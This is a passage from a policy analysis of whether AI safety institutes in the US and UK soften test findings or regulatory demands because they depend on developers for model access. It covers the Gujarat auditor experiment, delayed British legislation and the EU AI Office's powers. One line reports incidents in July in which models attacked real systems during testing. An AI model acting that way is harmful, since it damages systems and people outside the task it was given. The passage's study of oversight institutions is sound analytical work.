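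The difference in tone may have causes other than CAISI's dependence on American companies. DeepSeek's models came from a rival country. The Trump administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and Lutnick wanted to promote American ones. CAISI could have written the same report even if it had needed no American company's cooperation. The change of administration between 2024 and 2025 may also explain some of the difference. And DeepSeek's models may have been much easier to misuse, in which case the harsh report was accurate.

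Testers can describe their work more fully when a developer has published a model's weights, because they have few of the developer's secrets to protect. A vaguer report on a closed model might therefore reflect a legitimate duty of confidentiality rather than dependence on the developer.

American models with published weights would help separate the effect of needing a developer's permission from the effect of a model's nationality. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI used as one of its four comparison models and can test without permission. If CAISI wrote about such models as bluntly as it wrote about DeepSeek, that would suggest permission matters. If it wrote about them as gently as it does about closed American models, nationality would be the better explanation. A fair comparison would use the same tests on each group and ask readers to rate the wording without knowing which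 model it described. There are probably too few published reports to do this well.

Britain is a slightly better case because it has less at stake in the rivalry, though it is an American ally. UK AISI reported how many months GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were behind closed models. Its joint assessment with CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability. Its least flattering headline in 2026 was about an OpenAI model for which it had needed permission. This is some evidence that needing permission does not strongly affect what UK AISI publishes, but only from a handful of reports.

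### What happened to pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence on dependent inspectors comes from outside AI. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing the client.

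The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, plants could no longer choose their auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had missed nearly nine in ten violations, even if all those they reported were genuine. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, which honest mistakes would not explain. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the plants responded by reducing their pollution.

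Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. A few dishonest auditors therefore cannot fully explain the problem in Gujarat. But the researchers introduced repeat measurements and pay for accuracy at the same time as they ended the client's choice of auditor, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

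Dependence on access is like dependence on money because the organisation being inspected can withdraw something the inspector needs. Auditors in Gujarat lost income when they lost clients, and a safety institute would lose much of its reason to exist without access to models. Both therefore have a reason to consider how their current report might affect their future work.

The institutes are in a stronger position in other ways. Taxpayers fund them, so their staff get paid even if a developer refuses a test. Developers can't easily replace a government institute with a more obliging one, though they can send models to private testers or favour another country's institute. Developers also have less reason to press testers for a false report than plants in Gujarat did, because the state could punish the plants for violations, while a bad result from an AI institute carries no legal penalty.

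Any dishonesty would probably take a different form too. Auditors in Gujarat submitted false numbers, whereas an institute under pressure could reach a similar result by dropping a test or delaying a report, without writing anything untrue. The experiment shows that dependence can badly corrupt inspection, but its numbers cannot be used to estimate how often AI institutes soften their findings.

Some of the remedies would also apply to institutes. A law that guaranteed access would take away the developer's choice, much as random assignment did in Gujarat. Even without a law, a second team could repeat a random sample of an institute's tests once a model is public. METR's review of the July transcripts is a small step in that direction. Brundage and colleagues proposed other protections for private auditors, such as waiting periods before people move between an auditor and a company it has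 assessed. An institute that recruits from developers could adopt waiting periods immediately.

### Political dependence in Washington

An institute also depends on the government that employs its staff, and in the United States the government has probably affected publication more than any developer has. In August 2026, according to ABC News, Congress began asking why the American centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The centre had been named on the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which AISI lists with the date 23 July. It had still not resumed publishing in early November.

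The government has not publicly explained the halt. The centre had just lost its second director of the year, and the head of its parent body, NIST, has also been serving as its acting director. A small organisation without a permanent head might publish less because nobody has time to approve reports. The White House also completed its secret testing framework on 31 July, and officials may have decided that results should be secret too. Developers may have pressed for the halt, though OpenAI, at least, had publicly backed the centre.

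Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross's office had made the September request about British testing.

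In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics of the arrangement feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. A White House in dispute with a company could also press for a harsh finding, and the administration had already ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June.

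There is a reasonable case for moving the centre closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for it. Others told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, which would help a body with such a small budget. Developers may also take a tester more seriously if its results go directly to the people who decide which customers can have a model early. Briefing those people in private may do more good than publishing excellent reports that don't influence them.

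That case supports giving the White House the results quickly, but it does not require letting the White House control whether anyone else sees them. A director with a fixed term could brief the president's advisers and still publish unclassified findings on a set timetable. An informal reporting line offers much less protection, because staff have no written rule to cite if an adviser asks them to delay a report.

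Interference would be easiest to prove if officials had to record any request to change or withhold a finding and give the record to Congress or the department's inspector general. A less direct sign would be a pattern of the centre publishing bad results only about companies that were out of favour. Outsiders cannot look for that pattern while the centre publishes nothing.

UK AISI faces a similar risk because it is part of a ministry that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. It has continued to publish results that could annoy those companies, but it can do so only as long as ministers allow it, because no statute guarantees its right to publish.

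## Whether dependence softened what governments asked of developers

A government that depends on developers' goodwill may ask them for less than it wants, even before testing begins. British ministers promised binding rules on the most powerful models in 2024 but had introduced no such bill by December 2026. Jonathan Reynolds, while business secretary, said publicly that legislation could cause Britain to lose access to frontier models, though he was referring to British organisations' use of them. No public evidence shows that ministers dropped a rule to protect UK AISI's early access. In the United States, OpenAI twice proposed exempting developers who worked with the federal government from some state rules, but it does not appear to have secured that exemption.

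### What would have to be true

The claim that dependence softened a government's demands is useful only if evidence could show it to be false. It holds for a particular rule if:

- officials wanted the rule;
- they expected developers to withdraw or reduce cooperation if they imposed it;
- they dropped, delayed or weakened it;
- they did so because of that expectation, and would otherwise have gone ahead.

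Public documents can usually show whether officials wanted a rule and whether they dropped it, but motives are much harder to establish. Few ministers would admit that fear of a company had changed their policy, so their silence proves little. An abandoned bill is also weak evidence of fear, because governments drop promised bills for ordinary reasons too, such as a shortage of parliamentary time.

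"Access" has two meanings here. UK AISI needs access to a model to test it before release, while a hospital or bank needs to be able to buy the product. A developer can refuse one and allow the other. In September 2026 anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1, although UK AISI had not tested its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, before launch. A minister who fears losing the product may therefore weaken a rule without considering the testers.

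### The promised British bill

Rishi Sunak's government did not want a binding rule while it was seeking access, so there was no stricter demand for its dependence on developers to soften. A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government accepted that legislation would be needed eventually, once it understood the risks better. The policy was convenient for officials, who were negotiating access with three companies in the meantime.

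MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were less patient. In May 2024 they said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to Computer Weekly.

Labour, then in opposition, had already gone further. According to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, Peter Kyle said the party would make developers' voluntary commitments mandatory. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, the government repeated the aim in looser language in the July King's Speech, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

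Ministers stated what they wanted most clearly in January 2025, in their reply to the committee's report. They agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. They also planned to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. SCL describes the purpose as strengthening the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers, so the change would not necessarily let it demand access to models.

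The bill itself would have had to give UK AISI the power to demand models. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that Labour had originally planned a short bill requiring companies to hand over their models for testing by the institute. If so, ministers had wanted almost exactly the rule that would have ended UK AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill, and they gave it up, at least for a time.

The paper's reporting on the delay is also the best evidence of ministers' motives. In February 2025 it had reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the Trump administration and that they worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That worry was about how developers would react, but it concerned investment. Neither report's main claims include any worry among ministers that developers would stop sending models to the testers.

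By the summer Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. *Fake bridge, real consequences*, from the communications consultancy SEC Newgate, said this bill might not appear until mid-2026 and noted that more than 100 MPs and peers had joined calls for urgent regulation of frontier AI. Adding copyright made delay more likely, because musicians, publishers and AI companies were already fighting over whether developers could train on copyrighted work, a dispute that a bill about testing a handful of models did not need to settle.

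The mid-2026 date passed too. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, he also said that UK AISI already received recent core frontier models before deployment. This suggests a milder way cooperation might soften demands. If voluntary access seems to be working, a minister can put off a difficult bill without fearing anyone. Two months after Narayan's statement, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

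### What Reynolds said he feared

On 5 December 2026, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called on developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before release. Speaking on television the next day, Reynolds rejected calls for legislation. He said it would be counterproductive if Britain took "a regulatory, a legal step" and lost access to frontier models as a result (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

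The minister openly gave dependence on foreign companies as a reason not to legislate, but the dependence was on their products. Business Quarter reports that he thought Britain might end up without the technology it needed to deal with the risks, a reasonable concern for a country that wants to use AI to find flaws in its own software. He did not say that developers would retaliate against a new law by denying UK AISI access to their models.

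It is also unclear which law he was rejecting. Business Quarter describes it as a requirement for independent testing, while Faisal describes a law to slow down frontier AI, and the words quoted from the interview fit both descriptions. The difference matters because a developer might accept a three-week test but leave a market that limited how fast it could improve its models.

Reynolds also argued, without relying on fear, that no single country could solve the problem by legislating, because the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. Someone who believed this would see little point in a British law even if every developer promised to obey it. His remarks therefore show that the fear existed, but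 not that it decided the policy.

There is some evidence on how realistic the fear is. Smith reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has a binding AI law. If that law explained the entire difference between Britain and the EU, it would account for four releases in 100.

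The effect of a testing law could be smaller, because European privacy and competition rules may explain some of the delays, or larger, because the EU is a much bigger market than Britain and developers would be slower to abandon it. The average also treats every release alike, though losing one model that is very good at finding security flaws might matter more than losing ten minor updates. Still, the figures make a general withdrawal from Britain look unlikely. A few late models are a more realistic risk, which ministers could weigh against the benefit of guaranteed testing.

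The delay had begun by the end of 2024, under a different prime minister and when Kyle was the minister responsible for AI, so an interview in December 2026 cannot establish why it began. Reynolds may have been giving a reason ministers had privately held all along, or a new one.

### The partnership agreements

During the delay the government signed memoranda of understanding with three of the companies that the bill would have covered: Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The agreements mainly covered what the companies could do for Britain. Anthropic agreed to explore the use of its models in public services. OpenAI's agreement added possible investment in computing infrastructure, along with more sharing of technical information with UK AISI. Google DeepMind's included an automated laboratory and early access to scientific AI tools for British researchers.

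These agreements are not legally binding and do not stop Parliament from passing a law, but they changed the government's relationship with the developers. The same ministry was now responsible for UK AISI, the promised bill, and persuading the developers to invest. A civil servant drafting a legal requirement for developers to submit models might expect a colleague to ask how it would affect the OpenAI partnership.

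No published agreement offers lighter rules in return for investment or access, and nobody involved has publicly described such a trade. The timing could still raise suspicion, because the government signed with Anthropic on 14 February 2025, ten days before the Guardian reported that the bill had been delayed. But the newspaper's sources said the delay had begun before Christmas, and they linked it to Washington. To avoid suspicion, officials could state in the next agreement that it has no bearing on legislation, and give the negotiations to a different team from the one writing the rules.

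### Other explanations for the British delay

Growth policy explains much of the delay. The government had made economic growth its main aim, and in January 2025 it adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan written by Matt Clifford, who had helped arrange the Bletchley summit. With those priorities, it might have delayed a bill that AI companies disliked even if UK AISI had never existed. This explanation most directly fits the reported worry about the UK's attractiveness to AI companies.

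The evidence for American pressure is almost as strong. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and complained about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain, though Britain gave its own reasons. Later that year the two governments signed a technology agreement, which Washington paused in December amid broader trade disputes. British ministers therefore had good reason to think that a law aimed at American companies would damage relations with the United States.

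Britain was depending here on the White House rather than on the developers, so this does not support the softening claim. A law giving UK AISI a right to models would end its dependence on the developers but leave Britain just as exposed to the White House. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) similarly describe the new prime minister's difficulty as balancing domestic priorities with a sharpening geopolitical environment.

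The argument that testing has to come before rules is weaker now than when Sunak made it in 2023. It was reasonable then, when UK AISI itself thought the science too young to certify a model as safe. But ministers can require developers to let someone test a model without knowing which score would make it unacceptable. They would need that knowledge to ban the release of certain models, and a duty to provide access is a way of getting it.

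Ministers may also disagree with each other. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A few weeks earlier, Narayan had to assure the chair of the business committee in a letter that he had not written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation. He had instead published an article in the Times. Narayan (2026) also wrote in the letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which suggests it had not yet chosen one.

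### Whether UK AISI should have legal powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that voluntary access was too weak a basis for safety testing. It wanted the law to let testers compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to let the state block unsafe releases. Failures of access since then have strengthened its argument. Developers now decide how deep a test can go, but under such a law they would have to meet a legal minimum, and ministers would no longer have to worry that an unwelcome request might end cooperation.

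The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow bill on frontier AI but opposes making UK AISI a regulator, because that would threaten its position as a trusted, independent technical body. This argument has some merit. In 2025 OpenAI met UK AISI's testers about once a week and showed them unfinished safeguards. A company that expected the testers to fine it might send lawyers to those meetings and share only what the law required.

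The two positions are closer than they look, because the body that tests a model need not be the one with the power to demand it. A minister or separate regulator could order a developer to provide access, and UK AISI could test the model and report its findings. Some tension would remain, because the developer would know that the findings might lead to an order against it. But air accident investigators, who do not license airlines, manage to work with them on similar terms.

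The Tony Blair Institute also wanted the law to leave thresholds, model access and test methods to authorities with enough technical staff. This is sensible for test methods, which would soon be outdated if written into statute, but riskier for the basic right of access. If ministers leave both the minimum testing period and the required model version to later negotiation, developers will have another chance to push for weaker terms.

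Neither plan deals well with a conflict between governments. Suppose a British statute had required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 in August 2026 and the White House had asked it not to. Anthropic could have disobeyed the statute, annoyed the White House by complying, or kept the model out of the British market. The statute would have strengthened Britain's position, but ministers would still have had to take the dispute up with the White House.

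### What OpenAI offered in return for lighter rules

The most direct evidence that a developer treated cooperation as something to trade is OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, perhaps run by a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. The partnership would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies that took part would receive protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

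OpenAI explicitly proposed an exchange in which states would lose the power to impose certain duties and the federal government would gain voluntary cooperation that a company could presumably end. By then OpenAI had already agreed to federal testing in its 2024 memorandum, so it was also seeking a concession for something it had been doing without one.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary made CAISI the industry's main point of contact, which was something close to the front door, but OpenAI did not get the exemption. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws that summer, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The administration kept trying to restrain state laws by other means, citing growth and competition with China. That campaign seems unlikely to have been a concession made in return for test access, because the moratorium would have protected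 companies whether or not they let anyone test their models.

OpenAI tried a narrower version in California. In an August 2025 letter, it urged Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's frontier AI requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. Developers could then have satisfied the state law, which carried penalties, by signing a memorandum with no known penalties.

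California did not accept OpenAI's proposal. In September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law lets the state recognise equivalent federal rules for incident reporting, so a small part of OpenAI's idea survived, but a testing agreement does not exempt a company from the law. Anthropic had the same kind of federal agreement as OpenAI and endorsed the bill, so agreeing to tests evidently did not commit a developer to opposing rules.

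California is a poor test of the effect of dependence, however, because it had no testing institute that needed OpenAI's unreleased models and so had little to lose by refusing. Washington did have one, but it was already inclined to ask less of developers when OpenAI made its proposal. On his first day in office, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order, which required developers of very large models to report their safety test results to the government. The revocation was the largest reduction in what Washington asked of developers in these years. It fulfilled a campaign promise, and no evidence connects it with any fear of losing access.

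### The cut from 90 days to 30

The shortened review in Executive Order 14409 comes closer to meeting the conditions. Someone in the administration had wanted up to 90 days, and industry objected before the period was cut to 30.

A voluntary scheme also gives officials a practical reason to listen to developers. If a 90-day review would have kept the main developers away, the government would have been better off with a 30-day review that they accepted. As an invented example, suppose half the developers would accept 90 days and nine in ten would accept 30. Across all models, the longer review would give officials an average of 45 days per model (0.5 × 90) and the shorter one 27 (0.9 × 30), but the longer one would miss half the models. An official mainly worried about being surprised by a dangerous model could reasonably choose the shorter review, and would then be softening the request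 because the government depended on developers' cooperation.

No available evidence shows that the White House agreed to the cut because it feared companies would stay out of the scheme. David Sacks, a former adviser who had long favoured light regulation, reportedly intervened, and Trump has repeatedly argued against slowing American companies while China catches up. Either could explain the cut even if no company threatened to stay out. A memo recording that a named company would take part at 30 days and refuse at 90 would settle the matter. The government has withheld a draft from late May that might at least show what else changed.

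The administration's later actions suggest that it was not afraid to upset developers. Within a month of signing the order, it had forced Anthropic to suspend two models and asked OpenAI to restrict a third. It has federal contracts to award and legal powers over American companies. Britain has much less of either, so the same dependence on voluntary testing could soften its demands without softening American ones.

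### Cases where demands rose

Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that cooperation gave governments the expertise to ask for more. Officials who have never tested a model do not know that they need a version without refusal training, or that three days is too short for testing. In their view, nobody could have drafted a competent access law in early 2023, because no government had done such testing.

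British policy in autumn 2026 offers some support for this. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own systems, and said UK AISI's work had shown why independent scrutiny mattered. The same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." That demand is as strict as one a regulator might make, but a company that ignored it would face no penalty.

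A week later the government tabled its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes it, writes that it would let ministers require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer anywhere in the world could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the government's milder account of the purpose, which is to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring.

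The timing counts against the claim that dependence softened what the British government asked of developers. British access to American models was most fragile in September, when the White House asked developers to hold back new ones. UK AISI had only just resumed testing when ministers tabled the clause, which proposed sanctions on the companies that provided access. If fear of losing access had been driving policy, ministers would have had a strong reason to wait.

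Losing access does not seem to have prompted the clause either. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were already exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. That was several days before the public heard about Mythos 5.1. The July incidents, in which models attacked real systems during tests, are a more likely cause. UK AISI had discovered one of these incidents itself, so its testing contributed to the pressure for rules.

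The clause is still milder than the 2024 promise because it gives ministers a power they may never use, whereas the original bill would reportedly have imposed a duty on every leading developer. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will decide how the clause works, and these are the places to look for future softening. A useful record would list each duty in the first draft, who objected to it, and the reason officials gave for any change.

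Pressure for firmer requirements is coming from inside the state as well as from Parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and the company assess a model differently, and suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Metreweli wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Constantin (2026) quotes her reason in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*: "Released models cannot be recalled". Metreweli also contrasted UK AISI's annual budget, which she put at £80 million, with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, 25,000 times as much.

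Ministers have responded by taking the demand to international talks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports Andy Burnham's call on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent verification, and says it may act at home before the talks finish. An agreement among many countries would make it harder for a developer to penalise one of them. But pursuing one would also let Britain put off its own law for at least another year, and both the United States and China would have to be persuaded.

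### The European comparison

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, so the office does not depend on voluntary access. It can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the law or to investigate a systemic risk, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

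The office had apparently not announced any evaluation under this power by early December 2026. This is not very informative, because the power was only four months old and detailed rules for official evaluations were still in draft earlier in the year. The Act also does not guarantee the office time with every new model before release. On the day the power began, UK AISI had tested far more frontier models through voluntary access than the EU had tested under legal powers.

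But the EU made the demand. It relies on American models nearly as heavily as Britain does, and the companies did not leave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act, while Meta refused but remained bound by the law. Dependence on foreign models therefore does not by itself prevent a government from legislating. Britain could reply that developers might accept rules from the EU, with its 450 million people, that they would not accept from a market of about 70 million.

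The EU has legal powers over AI developers but has still faced pressure to ask less of them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, after complaints from industry and the US government. The EU's testers did not rely on developers' goodwill for access, so fear of losing that access cannot explain the proposal. Officials in Brussels and London were both concerned about growth and American displeasure, and those concerns may have been enough to delay legislation in both places.

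### How well the evidence supports each case

The grades below concern one question: whether a government asked for less because it needed developers' cooperation.

| Episode | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak's government relies on voluntary testing, 2023–24 | Unsupported | It did not yet want a binding rule |
| Britain delays its bill on the most powerful models, 2025 | Plausible | The promise and the delay are documented; the reported motives were investment and alignment with Washington |
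| Britain signs partnership agreements with three developers, 2025 | Unsupported | No published term or public account links them to lighter rules |
| Reynolds rejects a law, December 2026 | Documented for the use of models; unsupported for testers' access | He named the loss of frontier models as a reason, but also thought a national law would not work |
| Trump revokes the duty to report test results, January 2025 | Unsupported | He had promised to do so in his campaign |
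| OpenAI offers cooperation in return for relief from state rules, 2025 | Offer documented; effect unsupported | Neither Congress nor California granted the exemption it wanted |
| The White House cuts the maximum review from 90 days to 30, 2026 | Plausible | The cut followed industry objections, but nobody has shown that officials feared a boycott |
| The EU proposes delaying its high-risk rules, November 2025 | Unsupported | The law already gave its AI Office a right to evaluate models |
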